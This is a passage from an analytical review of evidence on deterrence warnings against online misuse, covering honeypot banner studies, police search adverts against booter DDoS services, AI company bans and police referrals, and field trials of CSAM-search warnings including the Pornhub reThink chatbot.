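The evidence is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. The dates and number of computers in Testa and colleagues' study match those of a second experiment in the 2014 paper, so the two probably share data. The one significant result from China concerned a command that intruders used first or second in few of the 478 attacks, and 36 comparisons would produce one or two significant results by chance. Howell and colleagues also counted only intruders who typed something, so they would have missed anyone the banner deterred completely. Some intruders may not have been able to read the banner. But Howell and colleagues report that Wilson's team found a narrower effect, with the banner making commands less likely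 during longer first visits and during later visits.

A more basic problem is that most of the "intruders" may have been automated programs. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, note that critics have faulted these studies for being unable to tell such programs from humans. Several of the experiments let an intruder in only after 150 to 200 wrong passwords, and few people would type that many by hand.

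Researchers tested this explanation by repeating the 2011 experiment on the same university's network for a year from June 2018. They added a third group of computers that displayed meaningless placeholder text the same length as the warning. Intruders broke into 410 computers, and neither text shortened their visits. In most sessions, the intruder never opened the kind of connection that would display a message. In another year-long run, the researchers asked intruders to solve a puzzle that programs usually fail, and found far fewer humans than earlier studies had assumed.

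The researchers also explained how a banner could shorten a visit without anyone reading it. An attacking program scans the server's reply for signs that it has got in, and a long, unexpected block of text can confuse it and make it disconnect. If that happened in 2011, the experiment measured a software fault rather than fear of being caught. The banner studies, whether their results were positive or null, are therefore weak evidence about how people respond to a notice of surveillance. Most chatbot users do read the screen, but a misuser who sends requests through a script would not see a warning.

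### Search adverts against paid attacks

Police adverts on Google are closer to a warning in a chat product, because people see them when they type a search, at or near the moment they intend to offend. The adverts concern denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or someone's home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month, and many buyers are young people who play online games.

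From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought adverts that appeared when someone in Britain searched for booter services. The adverts warned that denial-of-service attacks are illegal and linked to a page about the consequences for victims and attackers and legal ways to use the same skills.

In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of the adverts using decoy machines that booters mistake for usable relays, which let them count attacks and see each victim's country. During 2017, attacks were rising in both Britain and the United States, with trend slopes of 3.2 and 5.3 respectively. While the adverts ran, the American slope steepened to 6.8 and the British one fell to -0.1, almost flat. Growth in Britain resumed after August, about two months after the campaign ended. Attacks kept rising in France, Germany and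 several other countries until at least April 2018.

The adverts did not reduce attacks below their existing level, so Collier and colleagues concluded that the adverts had mostly kept new customers from starting. They doubted that this was classical deterrence, and thought the adverts had instead weakened the common belief among booter users that the attacks do little harm and are more or less legal. They found no consistent effect from news of prosecutions and sentences, which suggests that harsher punishment would not have achieved the same thing.

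The comparison is suggestive, but it has several weaknesses:

- Only one country ran the campaign, and the researchers compared trend lines without a formal test of the difference.
- The adverts reached few people. In January 2018 Google showed them about 12,700 times and they drew 517 clicks, a click-through rate (the share of people shown a message who click a link in it) of about 4 per cent. People may have taken in the text without clicking.
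- Just before the campaign, a British court sentenced a 19-year-old over a booter called vDOS. Attacks on British targets then fell by about 20 per cent for three weeks, which could explain the start of the flat period but not its length.
- According to Moneva and Leukfeldt, the NCA was also visiting suspected users at home and running workshops for them during the same period. A police officer at the door changes a young person's estimate of the risk far more than an advert does.

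Moneva and Leukfeldt studied later campaigns that the Dutch police coordinated in six European countries. For each campaign, they used a difference-in-differences design, which compared the change in attacks in the country with adverts to the change in three or four countries without them, such as France and Germany. They used the same kind of decoy data as Collier and colleagues, covering about two million attacks across twelve countries.

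| Campaign | Estimated effect on attacks | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, January–April 2021 | +6% | No |
| Netherlands, August–December 2021 | +30% | Yes |
| Denmark, December 2021–March 2022 | -27% | No |
| Finland, December 2021–March 2022 | +14% | No |
| Norway, December 2021–early March 2022 | -7% | No |
| Portugal, December 2021–March 2022 | -36% | Yes |
| Sweden, December 2021–March 2022 | +3% | No |

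The study found one significant rise in attacks, one significant fall and five results that could be chance, so it does not support the claim that the adverts reduce attacks. The two significant results are more likely to reflect the volatility of attack numbers than an effect of the adverts. Even the Portuguese result is fragile, because week-by-week estimates for that campaign were mostly positive relative to the week before it began.

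The study does not show that the adverts are useless either. An apparent fall of 27 per cent in Denmark could not be distinguished from zero, so the method could miss a fairly large effect. The data also record where the victims are, not the attackers. In leaked records from one booter, only 48 per cent of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands, and adverts shown there could not have reached the other attackers. The researchers also chose the comparison countries partly by dropping those whose earlier trends did not match, which can affect the estimates.

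Moneva and Leukfeldt offer several reasons why their results differ from the British ones. The home visits, alone or combined with the adverts, may have produced the effect in Britain. All the NCA's adverts also stressed the law, while some of the Dutch ones appealed to fellow gamers. Or the British finding may not have been robust. The home visits seem the most plausible reason, because they would have made the threat in the adverts credible.

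### Bans and reports by AI companies

An AI company is better placed than the police to make the threat of being caught credible, because it can see each request and link it to an account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company enforces its rules on violence. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context. If the staff find a serious breach, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the person from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

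A ban shows users that their misuse was noticed. They lose little where accounts are free, but the threat of a ban may still have some effect. For *Short of Suspension* (2021), Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment on Twitter, warning users that hate speech could lead to suspension. The researchers had no power to suspend anyone, so they changed only the perceived risk. The warnings reduced hateful language, by 15 to 20 per cent when politely worded, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings may reduce hate speech on Twitter, new study finds* (2021). A month later the effect had faded. A company that wants a lasting effect probably has to follow up its warnings, for example with a 24-hour pause like ChatGPT's.

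Reports to the authorities are a heavier consequence. The largest number concern child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI sends these to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse, which reviews them and passes them to the police. OpenAI sent 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The number of people involved is smaller, because OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image.

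Referrals over violence go directly to the police and are much rarer. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year, a little over two a day at a company with hundreds of millions of users (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown by place or outcome, no figure for an earlier quarter and no way to check the number. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, with updates every six months.

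Calculating how likely users are to be reported would require knowing how many made serious threats, how many of them OpenAI identified and how often the police acted. The published total of 200 could even lower the perceived risk if a potential offender compares it with the size of ChatGPT's audience. Examples of referrals that led to arrests would probably be a stronger deterrent.

Teenagers may fear being caught by a parent. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. In the terms of routine activity theory, this adds a guardian whom the user knows personally. It also gives a determined teenager a reason to use an account that isn't linked to a parent's.

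### The Tumbler Ridge case

The question of when a company should go to the police became urgent after an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about violence. It considered telling the Canadian police but decided against it because it did not judge the conversations to show an imminent and credible risk to others. The attacker had also opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooting.

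Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* had already described the standard: if a human reviewer saw an imminent threat to others, OpenAI could report the user. The dispute was over how much evidence the reviewer needed. People who talk about violence to a chatbot rarely set out a complete plan, so a reviewer who waits for one will report hardly anyone. But people also discuss violence when they write fiction, follow the news or vent their anger, and a low threshold would send police to the homes of many who pose no danger.

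OpenAI kept the standard but relaxed its evidence requirements. In its April statement, which does not mention Tumbler Ridge, the company still refers to an "imminent and credible risk" but describes its criteria as flexible. A case can now qualify even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would have referred the banned account under the new criteria.

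On 3 December 2026, after the change, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, citing a mass shooting in Canada among other cases. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), they asked the companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. They also objected that OpenAI still had no mandatory policy of alerting the police when a user indicates a plan to harm others.

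The two sides are arguing mainly about intervention rather than deterrence. A referral to police helps if officers reach someone before an attack, whether or not the user expected it. It deters only other users who hear that referrals happen. A ban without a referral may embolden the banned user, who learns that the company noticed and took no further action. A lower threshold for referral would raise the actual and perceived likelihood of a report, but it would also raise the perceived risk for people who are troubled but not dangerous.

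### Threats and people who might accept help

Some people who type a harmful request are frightened of their own thoughts and may respond to a threat only by hiding them. Someone who fears a police visit may stop telling a chatbot about violent feelings and so never see an offer of support. This objection is strongest for people who think about hurting someone or are sexually attracted to children, because help might prevent serious harm and they already have much to lose by admitting the problem. It is weakest for crimes such as buying a denial-of-service attack, where few customers need treatment.

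None of the experiments on banners, adverts or suspension warnings measured whether people later sought help. The closest evidence comes from a 2014 thesis by Hattie Jones, who used the same Chinese servers as Howell and colleagues. Howell and colleagues report that the moral appeal in the thesis reduced the number of commands intruders typed, while the legal threat and the vague threat increased it. This fits the idea that threats provoke defiance, but the result may reflect the behaviour of programs rather than people. The Twitter experiment, whose subjects were more likely to be human, gives some support for using a respectful tone.

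One reply to the objection is that a message can state the law without threatening the reader. A Dutch police advert about distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks read simply, "A DDoS attack is illegal". If Collier and colleagues are right, growth stopped in Britain because this kind of plain information corrected a belief that the attacks were practically legal. They also point out that messages are cheap and do not draw young people into the criminal justice system.

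Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that a police name or logo on an advert may seem threatening whatever the wording, and a legal notice from a company that reads its users' conversations may have the same effect. An AI company also cannot honestly leave out the risk of being reported, because it does report some users. But it can explain in neutral terms what it monitors and when it contacts the police, and make clear that asking for help is not itself a reason for a report. This assurance is credible only if the company's reviewers can distinguish a person who fears losing control from one who is planning an attack, and Tumbler Ridge showed how hard it is to judge danger from a conversation.

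## Removing excuses: what a warning message says

People often do things they know are wrong after telling themselves why it is acceptable this time. The American sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza called this neutralisation in a 1957 article on juvenile delinquency. They argued that most young offenders accept ordinary moral rules and suspend them only long enough to offend. If so, a message that answers the excuse when someone types a search or a prompt could lead them to apply the rule again. The "remove excuses" column in Cornish and Clarke's table of techniques follows the same reasoning.

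### Five excuses and possible answers

Sykes and Matza described five kinds of excuse. Here they are applied to misuse attempts, with a possible answer to each.

| Excuse | How a user might put it | What a warning could state | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "The AI made it, not me" | Users answer for what they ask the product to make | Set rules |
| Denial of injury | "No one is hurt, it is only generated by AI" | The law covers generated images, and a fake of a real person harms that person | State the harm |
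| Denial of the victim | "She posted the photo herself" | Posting a photo is not consent to a sexual fake | Alert conscience |
| Condemning the condemners | "These companies took everyone's pictures anyway" | Very little, though a civil tone avoids adding to the grievance | Avoid provocation |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | "My friend needs me to get back at him" | A lawful way to help the friend | Assist compliance |

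The excuse that an image is "only generated by AI" is harder to counter than older versions of it. A typical warning about CSAM tells users that a real child suffered when someone made the picture. A user who asks for an image of an invented child can dismiss this as untrue, and people are less likely to follow a warning they do not believe. A warning that cites the law is harder to dismiss, because many countries ban such images whether they are photographed or generated. A warning about harm is convincing if the user has uploaded a photo of a real person.

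Critics of the theory have pointed out that people may invent their excuses after the offence. If so, a warning before the first offence would have no excuse to remove, though it might still prevent a repeat.

A related belief is that ordinary rules do not apply online. Laura Quinten compared 74 men convicted of CSAM offences with 61 experts on such crime and 2,764 members of the German public, in a conference talk published in *Preventing child sexual abuse material offending* (Babchishin, Quinten and colleagues, 2025). The convicted men were the least inclined to see the internet as a lawless place. Quinten thinks being caught changed their minds, though nobody measured their views beforehand. She recommends using real examples to tell users that detection is likely.

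### Experiments on a fake pornography site

Surveys are a poor way to find out how people react to warnings about CSAM, because embarrassment affects the answers. Jeremy Prichard of the University of Tasmania and his colleagues instead ran honeypot experiments on people who did not know they were taking part. They set up a functioning fitness website for men and advertised it on social media to young Australian men. They placed a fake advert among the site's real ones for "barely legal" pornography, a legal genre that presents adult women as if they had only just come of age.

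A computer randomly assigned each person who clicked the advert to a group. The control group went straight to the fake site's entrance page, while the other groups first saw a warning that filled the screen until they dismissed it. The entrance page had buttons for entering and leaving, and anyone who chose to enter saw a maintenance notice instead of pornography. The researchers counted how many people tried to enter.

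*Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) reported the first trial, which ran from November 2017 to April 2019 and had 419 participants. According to CrimeSolutions, all four warnings began by saying that the women on the site were just above the legal age but might look younger. One added that health professionals believed such material might lead viewers to become aroused by children, and another that the women might suffer lasting distress. A third said that police might use internet addresses to trace users, and the fourth that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest.

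A further trial with 474 participants, published in 2024, tested the police message with a photograph of an arrest, and an offer of help that asked readers whether they were concerned about their pornography use and directed them to a men's support service. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues reported the results in *Online messages to reduce users' engagement with child sexual abuse material*, a review for the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British child protection charity that was planning a chatbot for Pornhub.

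| Message | People | Tried to enter | Odds ratio for giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 100 | 73% | – |
| Harm to viewers, or harm to the women shown | 74 and 65 | Up to 62% | About 1.7 for the weaker message |
| Police can trace users | 81 | 51% | 2.64 |
| Material may be illegal | 99 | 48% | 2.99 |
| Police can trace users, with photograph | 117 | 35% | About 5.0 |
| Offer of help | 120 | 40% | About 4.1 |
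| Offer of help, with photograph | 137 | 47% | About 3.0 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. In the control group, 27 people gave up and 73 did not, so the odds of giving up were 27/73, or 0.37. Among those told that the material might be illegal, 52 gave up and 47 did not, so the odds were 1.11. Dividing 1.11 by 0.37 gives an odds ratio of about 3. The share who gave up rose from 27 to 52 per cent, so the warning made people about twice as likely to give up, not three times as likely.

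The harm messages, which come closest to an appeal to conscience, were the least effective. A difference of 11 percentage points could be chance in groups this small, so the weaker harm message may have had no effect. The messages were also mild, because they concerned adult performers and reported what health professionals "believe". A statement about a child's suffering might be more effective.

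The offer of help did at least as well as the plain police message, although it contained no threat. This surprised the researchers, who said they did not yet know how to interpret it. The question about the reader's own habits may have prompted some reflection, or any interruption may have been enough.

Photographs made no consistent difference. The police message did better with a photograph, but the offer of help did slightly worse. The police message's gain was barely statistically significant, even before allowing for the number of comparisons.

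### The trial on sharing sexual images

The third experiment concerned the misuse of sexual pictures of real people, which image generators have since made easier. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) used the same fitness website to advertise a fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Over seven months, 528 of about 29,000 visitors clicked the advert.

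The warning said that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and it carried an endorsement from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the government's online safety regulator. One version added a nine-second animation of a man uploading an image and then being arrested.

| Group | People | Continued to the entrance page | Tried to enter | Odds ratio for giving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
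| No warning | 102 | 96 | 61 (60%) | – |
| Text only | 177 | 98 | 76 (43%) | 1.98 |
| Text and animation | 249 | 117 | 94 (38%) | 2.45 |

Both warnings reduced attempts to enter, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The researchers thought the animation was redundant because a full-screen message with a warning symbol had already got the reader's attention.

Most people deterred by the warning left as soon as they saw it. Those who continued to the entrance page were more determined than the controls. About 78 per cent of those who had read the text warning then tried to enter, compared with 64 per cent of the controls who got that far. This fits the idea that warnings mostly stop hesitant or curious people.

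Some visitors may only have wanted the free pornography and had no picture to upload. The warning may have made them wonder whether the site itself contained CSAM. Prichard and colleagues count deterring these visitors as a diffusion of benefits, a fall in offending beyond the people a measure was aimed at, because it kept them away from a place where they might later have shared an image. Nobody uploaded anything, so the trial measured interest in the site, not image sharing.

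### Limits of the trials

The control groups could turn back only at the entrance page, while the warned groups could also turn back at the warning. Any extra page loses some visitors, whatever is written on it. Giving the control group a neutral page would isolate the effect of the words. Researchers did this with placeholder text when they repeated the hacking experiment, but none of these trials did. The words probably had some effect, because all the warned groups met an extra page and their results still ranged from 35 to 62 per cent, which is hard to put down to chance.

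The "barely legal" trials also appear to have shared one control group, since both report a control group of 100 people, 73 per cent of whom tried to enter. If those people happened to be unusually keen to enter, every message in both trials would look more effective than it was.

Prichard and colleagues used legal pornography because they could not lawfully or ethically offer CSAM. They argue that warnings would work better against CSAM, since people who heed a warning about legal material should be even readier to heed one about a crime. This is plausible for someone close to a first offence, but a person who deliberately looks for CSAM has already accepted a serious legal risk and may well have an excuse ready. The trials provide no information about such people. Their findings apply best to the group the researchers wanted to reach, young men moving from legal pornography towards illegal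 material.

The samples were large enough to show that a full-screen warning has some effect, but too small to measure it precisely. For the text warning in the sharing trial, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.2 to 3.2, so the true effect could be slight or substantial. The researchers inferred the participants' age and sex from their advertising, and they counted internet addresses, though one person may have several. They observed only a first encounter with a warning and could not see whether people who left went to another site.

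CrimeSolutions rates these warnings "Effective". It based the rating on one message from the sharing trial and one from the first "barely legal" trial. The latter had the largest effect of any message in that trial.

Interviews with offenders are less encouraging. Most of the people interviewed for *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* had never come across a deterrence message. Those who had seen one online ignored it or closed the page, and one recalled continuing after reading that the images might be illegal. Because a study of offenders cannot include anyone whom a warning stopped, the interviews are weak evidence of how often warnings work, but they suggest that many people reach CSAM without seeing one.

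### Wording and repetition

Most of what researchers know about wording warnings comes from safety labels on things like machinery and medicines. The review by Prichard and colleagues concludes that people are more likely to follow a warning that is short, specific and believable, comes from a credible source and explains how to avoid the harm. They criticise a US government banner against hackers for being unclear and a Norwegian CSAM warning for its length of more than 170 words. Their own messages were one or two sentences long.

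The review also describes an experiment on people about to install malicious software. Without a warning, 10 per cent gave up. The share rose to 34 per cent with a message that the software broke security policy, 44 per cent with a message that it was illegal and its use was being monitored, and 63 per cent with a message that it could harm the user. Citing a rule therefore had some effect, but less than the other two messages. The most effective message appealed to self-interest, which a warning about harm to someone else cannot do.

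People may stop noticing a warning that they see often. Changing its appearance helps, and so does requiring the reader to respond before continuing. A chat product therefore has a reason not to add the same caution to thousands of harmless answers, because users who learn to skip it may also skip a warning that matters.

### Which messages people rank highest

The psychologist Caoilte Ó Ciardha of the University of Kent and his colleagues asked people to rank possible warnings for someone searching for CSAM. They suspected that messages about punishment might stop a search without changing what the person does later. They wrote messages on seven themes: legality, harm, attitudes, social norms, control, distress and stigma. According to Safe Online's *Deterrence and help-seeking* (2024), a summary from a funder of child protection research, participants in the later studies judged which messages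 would best deter people, encourage them to seek help and encourage them to report the material.

| Sample | People | Countries | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 878 | US | General public |
| 2 | 551 | US, UK | Had disclosed some risky or illegal behaviour, or a sexual interest in minors |
| 3 | 1,038 | US, UK, South Africa | General public |
| 4 | 1,556 | US, UK, South Africa, Mexico | Had disclosed some risky or illegal behaviour, or a sexual interest in minors |

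The team analysed the answers with the Plackett–Luce model, which uses each person's whole ranking and not only the first choice. The model gives every message a "worth", *w*. The chance that a message comes first is its worth divided by the total worth of all the messages. The chance that another comes second is its worth divided by the total of those left, and so on down the list. For three messages, the chance of the order A, B, C is

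*w*A / (*w*A + *w*B + *w*C) × *w*B / (*w*B + *w*C)

If messages A, B and C had worths of 3, 2 and 1, A would come first half the time, and the full order A, B, C would occur with probability 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. The researchers estimate the worths that best fit the rankings they collected.

Participants thought that messages about the law or the harm to children would be best at stopping further searches and encouraging reports. They thought these messages would be less effective at getting people to seek help, and preferred hopeful ones for that. One highly ranked message presented professional help as a way to stop searching and be free of shame, guilt and anxiety. This is consistent with the project's finding that people were more inclined to seek help if they felt distressed, believed they could do it, saw little stigma in it and thought others around them would do the same. There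 were some differences between countries.

A ranking records people's opinions about which message would work. Someone who has never looked for CSAM has to guess how a stranger would react. People with relevant experience are better placed to judge, but they too were answering a survey calmly, not in the middle of a search. A ranking also gives only the order of the messages, so the top one may have no effect, and the bottom one may be nearly as good.

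The behavioural trials did not match the rankings. On the fake pornography site, the harm messages did worst and the offer of help deterred people as well as the plain police message did. In a dark web trial by Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), a harm-focused message drew the most clicks to help resources, though the rankings would have placed it low for this purpose. The three studies involved different people and material, so the differences in their results may be real. Even so, a company choosing a warning should treat rankings as a source of drafts to test on users.

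### Reminding young users of the rules

Teenagers who share pictures of other teenagers were one reason for the sharing trial, but Prichard and colleagues could not lawfully or ethically recruit anyone under 18. They expect the results to hold for 15- to 17-year-olds, who behave much like young adults in this respect. However, in an earlier doctoral study of warnings about legal pornography, adolescents rated the threat that "police may be called" as less effective than adults did, perhaps because they knew enough about the technology to doubt it. Prichard and colleagues reply that their own message only stated the law, which a sceptical teenager has no reason to disbelieve.

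*Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) gives more direct evidence about reminders. It reports a trial on Pigg Party, a Japanese app where people chat through avatars and about two thirds of players are teenagers. A model predicted which players were likely to break the rules on sexual grooming and which were likely to be targets. From February to June 2022, the company sent a message to as many as 200 of these players a day. The message told them that their way of playing resembled that of people who had got into trouble, and repeated three rules: do not give out or ask for contact details, do not arrange to meet, and do not send pictures of yourself.

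About 12,800 high-risk players were in the group that received messages, and a similar number were in a control group. The reminders reduced violations by women, and also violations against them, over 12 weeks. They had only a limited effect on men, whom the model had rated as the greater risk. (The researchers inferred sex from the player's avatar.)

The reminder countered the excuse that "nobody told me", but it also told players that the company was analysing their behaviour, so the trial cannot separate the effect of being reminded of the rules from the effect of being watched. The reminder probably helped potential victims more than it deterred predators. It went out before anyone had broken a rule, and an AI company could likewise remind users of a rule when a conversation starts heading towards misuse.

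### The honesty pledge and terms of use

Much of the enthusiasm for prompting people's conscience came from behavioural science. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top rather than the bottom. They proposed that signing first brought ethics to mind before people had a chance to cheat. Their evidence came from two small laboratory experiments and a field study of 13,488 car insurance policies, in which customers who signed first reported driving 10.3 per cent more miles. They took this as a sign of honesty. Governments spent time and money putting the idea into practice.

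The result did not replicate. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies with 5,794 people, run by a team that included all five of the original researchers. Participants could earn more money by exaggerating their results at dice, word puzzles or number puzzles. Signing first made no difference in any of the studies. The last study repeated the most promising of the original experiments with 1,235 people instead of 101, enough to detect an effect one seventh the size of the original.

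In 2021 Data Colada, a blog where behavioural scientists check published research, showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. In the data, customers were as likely to have driven 500 miles as 40,000, and none had driven more than 50,000. Thousands of supposedly handwritten mileage figures showed no sign of rounding, although people normally round large numbers. The journal retracted the paper that year.

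Many AI products ask new users to tick a box accepting terms that forbid misuse. The signing experiments did not test such boxes, and Kristal and colleagues stress that their results concern where a signature goes and do not rule out an effect from oaths or honour codes. The experiments are still relevant to tick-boxes. People who signed at the end had already decided whether to cheat, so the studies in effect compared a moral prompt before the decision with hardly any prompt. That prompt also had a better chance of working than a tick-box, because people signed one specific sentence just before they could cheat. Users tick a box once, often without reading the terms, and may not make a harmful request until months later.

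The same evidence weakens the case for Birks and Clare's proposal that students sign declarations of authenticity, if universities expect signing itself to make students more honest.

Terms of use still remove the excuse that no rule existed, and they give the company clear grounds for suspending an account. To influence a user's decision whether to misuse the product, the company would probably do better to state the one relevant rule when a prompt sets off the trigger. It could test this by showing the rule to a random half of those users and a neutral page to the other half, then comparing how many in each group try again, including in new conversations.

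## Field evaluations of warnings on Pornhub and Google Search

The honeypot trials assigned warnings at random, but they were small and used legal pornography in place of CSAM. Two larger evaluations studied people who searched for CSAM on real services, one on Pornhub in Britain and the other on Google Search in nine countries. The researchers had records of a great many sessions but little control over who saw which message.

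### The warning and chatbot on Pornhub

Pornhub bans sexual material involving anyone under 18, but some people search for it there anyway. On 22 February 2021 its owner Aylo, then called MindGeek, began showing a warning to users in Britain whose searches contained a banned term. The page stated that Pornhub had banned the term because of its association with sexual images of children, and linked to Stop It Now, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's anonymous helpline and self-help website. Aylo compiles its list of banned terms partly from lists from charities and the police. The list has more than 28,000 terms in several languages, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink Chatbot evaluation*.

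On 11 March 2022 Aylo added a chatbot called reThink to the warning page. It opened in a corner of the page and looked like the customer service chat window on a shop or bank website (Smith, 2024, *Chatbots and warning messages*). The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes CSAM online, built the software, and clinicians at the Lucy Faithfull Foundation wrote the dialogue. Every reply came from a fixed script. Users could type, but about 80 per cent of those who responded only clicked buttons, which led them to the helpline, an email service, a live chat or self-help pages.

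Safe Online paid for the project. Aylo volunteered to host the chatbot and neither gave nor received money, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Pioneering chatbot reduces searches for illegal sexual images of children*. The warning and the chatbot changed several times:

| Date | Change on Pornhub in Britain |
|---|---|
| 22 February 2021 | Warning page introduced |
| 11 March 2022 | Chatbot added |
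| 11 May 2023 | New warning text |
| 8 June 2023 | Another new warning text |
| 6 July 2023 | Chatbot switched off |
| 3 August 2023 | Chatbot switched on again |
| 31 August 2023 | End of data collection |

Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), a team led from the University of Tasmania, evaluated the project in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* using two datasets from Aylo. The first gave the daily number of searches that triggered the warning from July 2021 onwards, with a gap in early 2022. The second covered every session with at least one warning between May 2022 and April 2023, including the text of each search and the titles of the videos opened.

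The project's best-known figure is 4.4 million warnings, which appears in WIRED's *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos* (2024). The headline overstates the data, because 4.4 million is the number of times the warning appeared, not the number of people who stopped. The total is also uncertain. Scanlan and colleagues added about 2.2 million warnings from before the chatbot's launch to 2.2 million from Aylo's web analytics for the period afterward. The IWF counted 2.8 million for the later period, and Aylo's session records contain 2.8 million for just twelve months of it. Using the higher count would bring the total to about 5 million, the number in the IWF's announcement.

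### The fall in searches

Searches that set off the warning made up between 0.05 and 0.12 per cent of all searches on Pornhub in Britain while the chatbot was running. Their share fell between July 2021 and June 2023, and the trend was statistically significant. Scanlan and colleagues compared three Julys:

| Period | What users saw | Searches that set off the warning, per 100,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
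| July 2021 | Warning only | 101 |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 80 |
| July 2023 | Reworded warning, no chatbot | 88 |

The share was about a fifth lower in July 2022 than in July 2021. However, the daily figures begin on 14 July 2021, so the first row covers less than three weeks, and the share varied far more from day to day in that period than in July 2022.

Scanlan and colleagues conclude that the warning and chatbot contributed to the fall, though they accept that other factors may have played a part. The data cannot separate these effects. Aylo supplied no figures from before the warning, so it is unclear how common these searches were without it or whether they were already declining. Regular users may also have learned that Pornhub blocked such searches and stopped trying there. That would be a success for Pornhub, but they may have kept looking elsewhere. Others may have avoided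 the trigger by wording their searches differently. Additions to Aylo's list would have raised the count, because a longer list catches more searches.

The evaluation included no daily figures from other countries, although users there were an obvious comparison group for the chatbot. Pornhub showed the warning page worldwide but the chatbot only to British users, so figures from another country for the same months would have shown whether searches fell there too.

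### The four weeks without the chatbot

Aylo switched the chatbot off for four weeks in July 2023 and left the warning in place. The share of searches that set off the warning was 9 per cent higher then than in July 2022, when the chatbot was running. This rise is informative because the share had been falling for two years. In the report for the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, Smith presents it as a sign that the chatbot had been deterring people.

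There are reasons to doubt this. Aylo had changed the warning text twice in the preceding two months, so a weaker text may have caused the rise. July 2022 and July 2023 also differed in other ways that nobody measured. In August 2023, when the chatbot was running again, the share did not differ significantly from its level before the chatbot was introduced. If the chatbot had kept searches down, the share should have returned to the lower level of the earlier chatbot period. That comparison rests on only four weeks, and Smith reports that the evaluators considered the periods too short for a reliable analysis.

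A better test, which a company could run cheaply, would have switched the chatbot on and off several times at random intervals and kept the warning text the same.

### Sessions with a single warning

The most quoted result is that 82 per cent of sessions with a warning had only one. The tables in the evaluation give this breakdown for the year from May 2022:

| Warnings in the session | Sessions | Share |
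|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,784,093 | 81.9% |
| 2 | 279,406 | 12.8% |
| 3 to 7 | 111,583 | 5.1% |
| 8 or more | 3,431 | 0.2% |

Scanlan and colleagues call the first row the "desist" group. Smith, Frost and Fisher (2026), in the Lucy Faithfull Foundation report *The power of warnings to prevent online child sexual abuse*, go further and describe these as sessions in which a single encounter was enough for users to stop. But without a group that saw no warning, we cannot tell how many of these sessions would have had no repeat search anyway. Some people type such a search once out of curiosity, and others use an ambiguous word by mistake.

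The way Pornhub defined a session adds to the problem. It identified each session by a cookie, a small file stored in the user's browser, so a session could last for months if the user never deleted the cookie, although 69 per cent lasted less than a day. Someone who used a private browsing window, which deletes its cookies when closed, would have started a new session each time. Five searches by the same person on five evenings would then look like five people who each stopped after one warning.

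The 82 per cent consists of two groups that should be interpreted differently. In about 730,000 of the single-warning sessions, the banned search was the first thing the user did on the site. These sessions averaged fewer than three searches, so the users had little opportunity to repeat the banned one. Scanlan and colleagues suspect that many of these users were browsing in private windows.

In the other 1.05 million single-warning sessions, users had searched for something else first. These sessions averaged 40 searches, although a minority of very active users raised the average. Many of these people had plenty of chances to search for CSAM again in the same session and did not. But one banned search among dozens also suggests a passing interest or an ambiguous search term, and such users may have needed little deterring.

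In sessions with up to seven warnings, the proportion of searches that triggered a warning was slightly lower in the last quarter of the session than in the first, but there was no such drop in sessions with eight or more warnings. This fits the theory that warnings affect weakly motivated users most, though people may also lose interest in a subject without any warning.

Many users stayed on the site after a warning. Those who began with a banned search opened about as many videos as the others, although they made far fewer searches. Since Pornhub checks videos before publishing them, these users were probably watching legal pornography. If the warning caused this, it redirected them to legal material on the same site.

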